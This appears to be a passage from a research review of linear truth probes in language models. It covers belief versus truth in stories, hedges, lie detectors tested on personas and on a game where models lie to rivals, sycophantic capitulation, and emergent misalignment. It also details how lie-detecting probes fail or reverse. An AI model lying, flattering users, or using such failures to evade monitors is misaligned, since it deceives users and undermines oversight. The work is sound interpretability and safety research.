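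A linear probe can also detect the hedge itself. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this in BGE-small, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that search systems use to find similar texts. A linear probe separated hedged from confident versions of claims such as "Alice is an admin" with a balanced accuracy of 1.00, meaning it classified every example correctly.

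The hedges barely changed the embedding as a whole. On a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, the confident claim scored 0.91 with "Alice is probably an admin" and 0.90 with an equally confident paraphrase. A small change can evidently be easy to detect with a probe that measures the right direction.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the test used new names but repeated the hedges from training. The probe could have succeeded by recognising words such as "probably". BGE-small is also not a chat model, so its embeddings may not resemble a chat model's activations.

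Kwon separately tested whether chat models act on hedges, using a program that decides who may open a file. The program's memory contained the false claim that Alice was an administrator. When the claim was stated confidently, all five models granted 81 percent of her requests, though that figure depended on which files she asked for. When the claim included "probably", two Claude models granted none of her requests, and the others granted 24 to 40 percent. Adding "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

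Chat models can use some hedges, so their activations must carry those hedges in some form. Whether a hedge changes a truth probe's score depends on the angle between the hedge's direction and the truth direction. Researchers could measure this angle by fitting both directions at the same token in the same chat model. If the directions were nearly perpendicular, "I believe" could make the model more cautious about X while barely changing the truth probe's score.

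## Do models store whose belief it is apart from what is true?

Suppose a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. To answer questions about the text, a model has to keep track of the cup's real colour, the colour Anna believes it is, and whose belief is false. If the model's activations store who believes X separately from whether X is true, one probe could read the believer while a truth probe reads whether X is true. Researchers have looked for this separation mostly in short stories about characters, and less often in what users say about their own beliefs.

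### Two labels for one claim

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from a collection called BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. They followed each story with a claim, such as one about what the pitcher contains, and gave each pair two labels, one for whether the character believes the claim and one for whether the story makes it true.

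| Does Noor see the swap? | Claim: the pitcher contains... | Does Noor believe it? | Is it true in the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

They ran these texts through Mistral 7B Instruct and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head they trained two linear probes, one for what is true in the story and one for what the character believes. The truth probes were accurate for many heads. The belief probes did no better than guessing for most heads, but were more than 80 percent accurate for a group in the middle layers.

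The design makes truth much easier to read than belief. Let s be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't, and let c be +1 if the claim names the new milk and −1 if it names the old milk. If +1 also stands for "yes" in the labels, then

truth in the story = c

Noor's belief = s × c

The swap happens in both versions, so a probe can get the truth label right by detecting whether the claim mentions the milk that came last. A linear probe can't multiply features together, so it can read Noor's belief only if the network has already combined what she saw with the content of the claim. An accuracy of 80 percent on belief is therefore more impressive than a higher accuracy on truth.

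Zhu and colleagues also trained a single classifier to predict both labels at once, which gives four classes. This worked well on some heads in the middle layers too. The joint task requires less of the model, though it sounds harder. If a head carried s and c as two separate numbers, the four classes would sit at the corners of a square, and a linear four-way classifier could pick out each corner even if the model had not computed what Noor believes.

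To test whether models use these signals, they added a multiple of a probe's direction to the most informative attention heads while the models answered questions about what characters believe. The table shows the models' accuracy when the character saw the event, their accuracy when the character missed it, and how often they got both versions of a scenario right.

| Added direction | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both |
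|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction for the character's belief alone had very little effect. The direction in the last row, which came from the four-way classifier, pushes a model towards attributing false beliefs. As expected, it helped with characters who missed the event and hurt with those who saw it. Mistral still did much better overall. DeepSeek 7B did no better overall than with a random direction, so in that model the intervention seems to have replaced one kind of error with another.

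### More models and different prompts

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of stories and labels to probe 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. They probed the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Even in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, probes were 95 percent accurate on what was true in the story. So small a model seems unlikely to follow the plot, which strengthens the suspicion that probes can predict this label from little more than the order of events.

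The character's belief was harder to decode. Accuracy reached around 80 percent in Llama 2 13B and about 60 percent in Pythia 12B. Fine-tuning on instructions or human preferences raised accuracy by as much as 29 percent in Llama 2 7B and 26 percent in Pythia 6.9B, but made almost no difference in Llama 2 70B.

A probe on the largest model has 16,385 parameters, enough to fit a lot of noise. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore retrained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also compressed the activations to a small number of dimensions before training and kept most of the accuracy. So the probes picked up a real pattern in the Llama models, though Pythia's accuracy was too low for the comparison to mean much. But shuffling destroys every pattern in the labels, including the shortcut from the order of events, so the control can't show which pattern a probe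 used.

They then changed the prompts. Putting ten random tokens before the claim lowered accuracy on the character's belief, and so did adding an irrelevant claim from another story. Specifying that the claim referred to the end of the story didn't help, even though Noor's beliefs can change along the way. Stating her initial belief outright, as in "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk", raised accuracy. Probes for truth in the story stayed at about 95 percent accuracy or better throughout. A probe for a character's belief may therefore fail on wordings that a truth probe handles well.

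For steering, they built a vector from pairs of completions to the same story, such as one stating a true belief and one stating a false belief:

v = average of [a(story, positive completion) − a(story, negative completion)]

where a is the activation at some layer. With this vector added, Llama 2 13B Chat went from 47 to 91 percent of scenarios with both versions right, and Llama 2 70B from 78 to 95 percent. Accuracy rose for characters who saw the event as well as for those who missed it, so this was not the trade-off that Zhu and colleagues' method produced in DeepSeek. The vector also helped when the model had to infer a belief from a character's actions.

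Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. The vector might instead push the model towards completions that fit the story, regardless of whose perspective they reflect. Adding it while the model answers questions that involve no one's beliefs, such as what the pitcher contains, would help to decide between these interpretations.

### The "self" label

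The truth label in Zhu and colleagues' experiments depends only on the story. They describe it as the belief of an all-knowing spectator, and take the accurate probes as evidence that the model represents its own belief. But if Mistral misread the story and would answer that the pitcher still holds oat milk, the label for "almond milk" would still be "true", and a probe that correctly read the model's own view would be scored as wrong. When the model understands the story, its view matches the label, so accuracy can't show which of the two the probe reads. "Self and other" in these experiments therefore means truth in the story and the character's belief.

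A label for the model's own belief has to come from the model. For one dataset in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice science question with no opinion in the prompt, record its answer, and then add a user who prefers the same answer or a different one. The recorded answer is close to what this reference calls a default belief. It can be wrong, so it can differ from both the fact and the user's opinion.

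This would be harder to do for Noor, because the model has no view about her pitcher outside the story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model answers that the pitcher contains almond milk, it may be reporting what it takes to be true or continuing the fiction, and we can't tell which from these stories.

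### Connecting a belief to its holder

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama 3 70B Instruct connects a belief to a person in simple stories. Decoding a belief label from a model doesn't show how it makes this connection. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

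They found that the model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", the activations also carry the marks for the second character and the second container. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the last token carries the same two marks, and attention finds the place where they match. The model first retrieves another mark, meaning roughly "the second drink", and in later layers uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

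An experiment that copied activations between two stories supports this account. The answer in the original story was "coffee". The second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that its answer, "tea", came first. Copying the last token's activations from the second story into the original at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original. Copying them after layer 56 made it answer "tea". So the activations carried the answer's position in the middle layers and the drink itself in the later ones.

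This shows how a model can keep Bob's belief apart from Carla's, at least when it answers correctly, as it did for all 80 stories in the experiment. But nobody in these stories believes anything false. Bob is either right about what is in a container or doesn't know, so the stories can't show how a model keeps a belief apart from the facts.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts in which a belief conflicts with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At two places in the text, they found small subspaces, each made up of a few directions in activation space. Copying only the part of the activations in one of these subspaces from another prompt changes the answer.

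In three models, a subspace at the colour word that was trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87 to 95 percent of its full effect on average. The part of the activations that controls which colour the model names was therefore largely the same for a believed colour and a real one.

Steele and colleagues found the difference at the end of the question. When they copied a subspace there from a prompt about another object in another colour, the model switched every time from the object's real colour to the one Anna believed it to be, or the reverse. It never named the colour from the other prompt. Belief and reality had separate subspaces, and substituting one for the other recovered at most 28 percent of the effect. Removing the belief subspace from an ordinary run of OLMo 2 7B cut its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero.

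On this account, a value slot stores "blue" without marking it as true or merely believed, and a router selects which colour to use when the model is asked. A truth probe that reads only the slot would not distinguish Anna's belief from the facts.

Yet an ordinary linear probe at the colour word distinguished colours in the belief sentence from colours in the reality sentence with perfect accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. This isn't surprising, since "Anna believes" appears a few words earlier and affects the activations at the colour word. A probe can therefore find information about the believer at a position where the model's answer doesn't depend on that information.

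The router may not be specific to belief either. The companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared beliefs with paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A subspace trained to control one of these settings also controlled the others, at 71 to 89 percent of its full effect depending on the model, and belief did not stand out from the rest. The apparent signal for "someone believes this" could therefore be a signal for "this isn't the actual situation". A researcher who wants a probe for believers should check it on "In the painting, the cup is blue". A prompt in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green and the cup is really red would test whether the model separates the two beliefs from each other and from the truth.

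### Facts recalled against a stated belief

Steele and colleagues' prompts state the real colour, but when a user misstates a fact about the world, the model has to supply the truth from memory. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this second case in *Mechanist*, using an automated research system whose agents run on Claude Opus 4.7. Their prompts state a false belief held by "I", James or Mary, then ask either for the fact ("In reality, ...") or for what that person thinks.

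In Pythia 1B, the system found different attention heads for the person's belief and for the fact. Switching off one head cut accuracy on the person's belief from 86 to 34 percent and left accuracy on the fact at 71 percent. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the fact from 78 to 21 percent, while accuracy on the person's belief rose to 100 percent. Switching off random heads changed little.

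The *Mechanist* study calls the model's answer to the factual question its "personal belief", but the researchers scored that answer against the facts, so the label has the same problem as Zhu and colleagues' label. The three heads may simply favor remembered facts over words in the prompt, while the single head does the opposite. That would explain why, with the three heads off, the model mostly gave the answer named in the prompt, whichever question it was asked. Replacing "James believes that" with "The sign says that" would show whether the heads' effect has anything to do with belief.

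The study also trained a small neural probe to recognise which question a prompt contained, then strengthened the matching heads. This raised Pythia 1B's accuracy on new facts by 8.8 points. It is about as close as any 2026 work comes to reading a user's belief separately from a fact, but the probe only has to recognise the question, which it can do from the wording.

Some evidence suggests that the result extends to the first person. The system located the heads using only sentences about James and Mary, but the tests also included "I". In one example, the speaker falsely believed that hydrogen has atomic number 3. Asked what the speaker thought, the model answered 1, the correct number, and strengthening the head for attributed beliefs changed its answer to 3. The same head can therefore affect answers about both "I" and "James", at least sometimes. Larger models also make this error, which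 resembles the one KaBLE found. In the study's tests, GPT-5.4 always gave the right fact but reported the other person's belief only 49 percent of the time.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

Models can treat a user's belief differently from someone else's even if they store both in the same way. Wang and colleagues studied how seven models respond to a user's wrong answer, and also compared first-person and third-person phrasing. In one condition, the user claimed some level of expertise and said "I believe" the answer was B. In the other, the prompt described a person with the same expertise and said "they believe" it. First-person phrasing raised agreement with the wrong answer by 13.6 percent on average.

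The two phrasings also formed separate clusters in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 32, the last one, prompts grouped by grammatical person regardless of claimed expertise. Wang and colleagues report that the average activations for first-person and third-person experts were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04. The angle alone is weak evidence of a large difference, because they first compressed the activations with a method that normally subtracts the overall average. After that subtraction, even similar groups can point in very different directions. By the last layer, the activations may also reflect the answer the model is about to give.

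The clusters could mean that the model stores what the user believes. They could reflect a social cue, since the user is the one who will read the answer and may want agreement. Or they could be a trace of the words "I" and "they". The experiment can't separate these explanations because the pronoun and the believer changed together. Four sentences would separate them:

| Sentence before the question | Contains "I"? | Who believes it? |
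|---|---|---|
| "I believe the answer is B." | yes | the user |
| "The person asking you this believes the answer is B." | no | the user |
| My colleague wrote: "I believe the answer is B." | yes | a colleague |
| "My colleague believes the answer is B." | no | a colleague |

If the clusters reflect the pronoun, the two sentences with "I" should share a cluster. If they reflect the user's belief or a tendency to please the user, the two sentences about the user should share one. To tell a stored belief from a social cue, an experimenter could copy activations from a prompt in which the user believes C into one in which the user believes B, then ask the model both "What do I think the answer is?" and "What is the answer?" If only the first answer changes to C, the activations carry the content of the user's belief. If only the second does, they carry pressure to agree.

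*THESIS-MoE* (2026) controls for part of this by comparing each question with a version that neutralises the user's opinion. A model therefore doesn't count as giving way to the user if it would have given the same answer anyway. This isolates the effect of the stated belief, but all the explanations predict an effect.

Models seem to process at least some social cues largely separately from truth. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer. The resulting direction overlapped only slightly with "truthful" directions from earlier work, and the most influential heads attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. A model could therefore give in to a user while a truth probe's score barely changed. But doubting an answer is different from stating a belief, and the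 result doesn't show that the model stores what the user thinks.

### Reading the claim and the believer together

A reliable signal of whose belief a claim is would make a truth probe's score easier to interpret. If a chatbot writes "Paris is in Spain" and the score is low, the chatbot may be lying. But if the other signal marks the claim as the user's belief, the chatbot is probably repeating the user's mistake.

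The signal would also help to explain why a truth probe's scores differ between "X" and "I believe X". Let u be the direction that separates believers, scaled to length one. Removing it from the activations gives

h′ = h − (u · h)u

If the truth probe gives "X" and "I believe X" the same score once u is removed, and still separates true claims from false ones, information about the believer probably caused the original difference. This test works only if u and the truth direction are reasonably distinct. Otherwise, removing u also removes some of the truth signal.

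A model that succeeds on the prompts about Anna's cup may still fail on a bare "I believe that Paris is in Spain". The cup prompts contain two colours and a question that selects one of them, whereas the bare sentence mentions only Spain, so the model has to recall France without being asked. If models separate belief from fact mainly when they reach a question, as Steele and colleagues' results suggest, a probe at the full stop may read the claim before that happens.

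"Anna believes X" also names the believer, whereas the model has to infer who "I" is. If the speaker is only hedging, a model that interpreted the hedge correctly would represent "I believe X" as a slightly weaker version of "X", even if it kept Anna's beliefs completely separate from the facts.

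## When the model itself speaks, does a probe follow its belief or its words?

A chatbot that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may be mistaken, lying or playing a character, and anyone monitoring it would want to know which. A speaker lies by asserting X while believing not-X, so a lie detector must read what the model believes, whereas a fact-checker must determine whether X is true. Researchers have proposed truth probes for both jobs.

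A probe could also fail at both by following the model's words, meaning the answer the model is about to give, regardless of its default belief. A model's default belief is the answer it gives consistently as the ordinary assistant.

### Scoring a mistake, a lie and a role

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and a probe scores the model's answer. The table shows the score if the probe follows the truth, the model's default belief, the belief of the character the model is playing, or the model's words. When the model plays no character, the third is the same as the second.

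| What happens | Answer | Truth | Default belief | Character's belief | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest, correct answer | Canberra | high | high | high | high |
| An honest error | Sydney | low | high | high | high |
| A lie | Sydney | low | low | low | high |
| A role-played falsehood | Sydney | low | low | high | high |
| A mistaken model tries to lie | Canberra | high | low | low | high |

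A fact-checker flags the honest error but passes the answer in the last row, and a probe for default belief does the reverse. But the probe gives the lie and the role-played falsehood the same low score, so a monitor would need other evidence, such as the model's instructions, to tell them apart.

Whether a role-played falsehood should count as a lie is debatable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts any statement that contradicts the assistant's default belief, even if it fits the character, because users see the same false content either way. That seems a sensible rule for a monitor, because a company can assign its chatbot a character through instructions in the system prompt, which users often can't see. But if a user asks the model to play a flat-earther, its statements are more like an actor's lines, and the model deceives nobody.

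### Alice and Bob

An early experiment tested models whose output could differ from their knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

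They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer were the same, and tested them on Bob's, where the two could differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually still read the correct answer. In later layers, their readings were harder to predict.

The results are in terms of

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75 percent of the gap. The floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75 percent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

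These results are good evidence that a probe can follow what a model knows when the model outputs something else. They are weaker evidence about lies, because the models had no reason to mislead anyone. Fine-tuning taught them to give Bob's answer in Bob's prompts, which is closer to playing a mistaken character than to lying.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that measures how far the probe scores from all layers lie from the usual scores for Alice's easy questions, which doesn't require reading belief. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any labelled examples of wrong answers. But all of Bob's prompts contained his name, so the detector could have succeeded by responding to an unusual context rather than an untruthful answer.

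### Why a probe can rank lies backwards

Jayabahu's flag game, in which the model tells allies the truth and lies to rivals, has much the same design as the Alice and Bob experiment but produced a very different result. When the model spoke to rivals, the probe trained only on cases with allies ranked the flag's true value almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006.

Let A be the probe's AUROC for the true value. With rivals, the prescribed answer is 0 when the flag is 1, and 1 when the flag is 0. Scoring the same probe against the prescribed answer therefore reverses every label, which gives

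AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − A

if ties count as half. A probe that follows the prescribed answer perfectly must therefore score 0 for the true value, and reversing its output would recover that value.

The 0.006 comes from the last layer, but in every case Jayabahu plotted where the probe ended up reversed, a probe trained only on allies read the true value perfectly at some earlier layer. This fits what Mallen and colleagues found in the middle layers. The last layers probably hold mostly what the model needs for its answer. The model answered with a letter whose meaning changed on every trial, so the probe wasn't simply reading the output symbol.

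It is less clear whether the reversed probe follows the answer the game prescribes or the answer the model is about to give, because this model lied to every rival and the two were identical. The probes did not reverse in the two models that gave every rival the same answer, although the game prescribed the opposite of the flag for these models too. This suggests that a probe reverses only if the model itself works out the false answer.

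Jayabahu tested whether probes merely read a copy of the flag's value from the prompt by making the model work out the value itself. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Probes trained on both allies and rivals read a stated flag by layer 4 of Gemma 2 9B. They were at chance on the inferred flag up to layer 16, then rose to a perfect score, which makes copying an unlikely explanation.

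This version is still not a full test of lying, because the models had written instructions to deceive. Three attempts to train a model through reward to lie about an inferred flag only to rivals failed. In one repeat with written instructions, the Gemma model lied to rivals only 54.5 percent of the time. A probe trained only on allies also fell below chance in that repeat, but only to 0.374 at layer 40.

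Jayabahu also added the probes' directions to the activations to test whether this changed what the model told rivals. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the direction trained on both groups moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 percent when the flag was 1, while the direction trained on allies alone moved it between 16 and 93 percent. So the direction that was worse for reading the truth had more influence on what the model said, though adding the same amount on every trial might just favour one answer.

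### Playing Darwin

In the flag game, the model gives rivals a false answer because the task requires one. A model playing Charles Darwin says false things because Darwin believed them, and a probe might follow Darwin's beliefs instead of the model's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests this with 15 historical personas. Ten are real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

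Each persona has 120 false claims that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. Another 120 false claims cover matching topics, but the person would have rejected them. If a probe follows the truth or the model's default belief, both sets should get low scores. If it follows the persona's beliefs, the first set should score higher.

The probes were logistic regressions trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The researchers put their scores on a common scale,

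z = (score − average for false claims) / (average for true claims − average for false claims)

so that an average false claim scores 0 and an average true claim scores 1. They then compared z before and after several kinds of training.

Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in the persona's voice. Character training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the persona's outlook, then trained it on the persona's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers used models with no historical persona that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

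The researchers also tested the model's behaviour. They wrote a false claim as if the model had said it, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
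| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed the model's words far more than it changed the probe's reading. The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4 percent of the time, yet they usually withdrew the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often while keeping the persona's voice. When challenged on true claims that the persona would also have accepted, they defended them 64.9 percent of the time, so they weren't just giving way to the user.

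The three shifts are not directly comparable, however. The shift for bad medical advice averages two kinds of claim, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the behavioural rates in that row cover 13 kinds, including harmless ones. These models defended false claims at high rates in every category, but the probe's reading barely moved (+0.01) for ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". A model can therefore defend a claim that a truth probe still scores as false.

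The figure for character training depends heavily on how it is measured. The +0.124 comes from layer 30 and compares the persona's false beliefs with the falsehoods it would reject. The researchers' check found that probes trained on plain text ranked true and false claims in the chat format no better than chance there. At layer 56, where the probes did transfer, the figure is +0.201. Both figures come from probes retrained on each trained model. The original probe gives only +0.04 at layer 56, but +0.39 if the researchers keep its direction and recalculate the two averages that set the scale. All these estimates are positive, so character training probably moved the model's activations towards "true", by an uncertain amount. The trained models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model, which suggests that the change wasn't limited to the probe's readings.

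The bad-medical-advice result depends less on whether the probe is retrained. For claims that deny atrocities, the shift was +0.29 with a retrained probe and +0.48 with the original. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the difference from persona fine-tuning either. When the researchers trained a model on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical dataset, its probe readings shifted by +0.17, compared with +0.44 for the misaligned model in that comparison.

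Instructions to play a persona lowered the probe's scores for false claims, but less for claims the persona would accept than for claims it would reject. The difference was positive for all 15 personas. Part of this difference seems to come from historical material in general. Putting facts about a persona's life in the prompt produced a difference of 0.88 on the probe's raw scale, while facts about other historical people still produced 0.67. But on Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography had a positive effect.

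The persona's beliefs may also have their own direction in the activations. A second probe was 95.2 percent accurate at separating false claims the persona would accept from false claims it would reject. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not just detecting what people of the time believed. The second probe may not have been detecting those beliefs either, because some of the rejected claims were about invented events, which may differ from superseded science in other ways.

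The researchers acknowledge that their truth probe may respond to coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also note that the persona's false beliefs are plausible, unlike most of the false claims in the probe's training set. Persona fine-tuning raised the probe's score for those beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, already more than a third of the way from "false" to "true".

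### A flat-earther's answers

In the persona study, the probe read claims that the researchers had placed in the user's turn. They report that moving the claims to the model's turn made little difference, but the model still hadn't generated them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses answers that models generated. It has 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and 1,486 questions on which the persona's beliefs contradict the facts. Three models answered each question once as the persona and once as the ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 answers.

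To establish the default belief, the researchers asked the ordinary assistant each question five times, with some randomness in its answers. They kept the question only if the answers were correct.

The researchers tested eight linear probes from earlier work. Most did well when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that test, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that a flat-earther persona, for example, sometimes replies that the Earth is round.

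They also built three smaller tests that separate truth from something that often goes with it. In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the false answer becomes more likely than the true one. In the character test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. In the instruction test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

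The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is the probe that the researchers propose.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood test | Character test | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claims | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same claims in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
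| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Claims plus answers that defy instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on plain claims was weak with both kinds of prompt, but the same claims worked much better in a chat format, so its poor result seems to come mostly from the format rather than the persona. The adapted probe largely followed the default belief even when the model was playing a character.

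By contrast, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It reads the model's activations as the model answers that follow-up question. A flat-earther character who has just said that the Earth is round might well answer yes, because the character believes that statement is false. If so, the probe followed the character's belief. But it did well on the test with Nora, so this explanation may be incomplete.

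Nearly all the earlier probes ranked answers backwards on the instruction test. One exception reached 0.956, but it ranked them backwards on other tests. As in the flag game, probes trained where honest answers were also the expected ones gave high scores to whatever was expected. But a test with brackets is a narrow measure of obedience, and the probes might have reacted to the mismatch in formatting without representing anything as general as "compliance".

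The proposed remedy adds training examples in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, with a system prompt to always answer "No" and a user asking whether oxygen has the symbol O, the researchers label "Yes" as honest. These examples are close to what the likelihood and instruction tests measure, so perfect scores on those tests aren't surprising. The persona result is better evidence because the probe's training set contained no personas.

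Fictional personas were the hardest for the proposed probe. Its AUROC was 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.894 for a citizen from *Star Trek* when both answers came after the persona prompt. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal. It is one in the books, so an unclear question may partly explain the probe's lower score. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three smaller tests but scored 0.171 after persona prompts, so something those tests don't measure must also mislead probes.

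The stress test distinguishes the assistant's default belief from a character's belief, but not from the truth. The researchers removed every question the assistant got wrong, so its default belief matches the truth on all the remaining questions. This excluded honest errors, on which a lie detector and a fact-checker should disagree.

### Honest errors and a user who objects

*Not One Belief* reports some honest errors. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, and 81 of its answers were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked again. Starting a new chat corrected none of them, so they are close to being false default beliefs. But the model may not have held them firmly. When the user gave it the option to abstain, it abstained on 94 percent of these questions, compared with 62 percent of the questions it had answered correctly.

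The study's probe was a logistic regression trained to tell the model's correct first answers from its wrong ones. On held-out questions, its AUROC was 0.848. A probe for default belief should give a stable error a high score, because the model believes it. This probe gave errors low scores, so it initially tracked correctness, if roughly, perhaps by detecting the model's uncertainty.

The table shows how much this fixed probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, changed on average after another message from the user.

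| User's message | What the model's answer did | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | stayed wrong | +0.38 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | stayed wrong | +0.27 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | went from right to wrong | −0.35 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | stayed wrong | +0.27 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | went from wrong to right | +0.64 |

The study ties the probe's output to the answer the model keeps, because the output rose even when that answer stayed wrong. The output also rose when the model corrected itself and fell when it dropped a correct answer, but a probe that followed the truth would do the same. After the user objected and suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649, so it had become much worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

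The changes in the table probably exaggerate the effect, because the probe had seen the same questions in training. It separated right from wrong answers perfectly on those questions, so its outputs for wrong first answers were already close to 0 and could hardly fall further. On questions left out of training, the output still rose by a substantial 0.32 after the user asked again. For Llama 3 8B, the rise was 0.20. Four other models showed no reliable rise, and in some of them the output fell. The researchers ran this check only for users who asked again or agreed, so the evidence is weaker for wrong answers that the model keeps after the user objects.

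The probe's output could rise in this way even if the probe had not switched from tracking truth to tracking belief. Repeating an answer makes it more likely as text, which would raise the output of a probe that partly tracks likelihood. But on the errors that remained, changes in the probe's output were only weakly related to changes in likelihood, so likelihood is at most part of the explanation.

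Stable errors would also fill the gap in the stress test. An experimenter could take questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong, put its usual answer and the correct one after the same prompt, and compare the proposed probe's scores. A higher score for the usual answer would mean the probe follows default belief, as a lie detector should. A higher score for the correct answer would suggest that the probe is a fact-checker, and that the model has information about the correct answer that it doesn't use when it replies.

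## Can a probe check what a model says about its own beliefs?

Suppose a model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it then says "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia", its report about its own belief is true, even though Sydney is not the capital. A report of the form "I believe X" is true if and only if the model believes X, so checking it requires measuring the model's belief in X.

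A truth score for the sentence "I believe X" doesn't provide that measurement. The Sydney report accurately states the model's belief, but the same model might falsely say "I believe the capital is Canberra" to please a user who thinks so.

| What the model says | Is the embedded claim true? | Does the model believe it? | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe that Sydney is the capital" | no | yes | yes |
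| "I believe that Canberra is the capital" | yes | no | no |

If the probe follows the embedded claim, it gives the true report a low score and the false report a high one. A probe that follows the truth of the whole sentence still reads only the model's activations, so its score shows at best whether the model takes the report to be true. The score would then reflect whether the model believes that it believes X, whereas the report is true if the model believes X.

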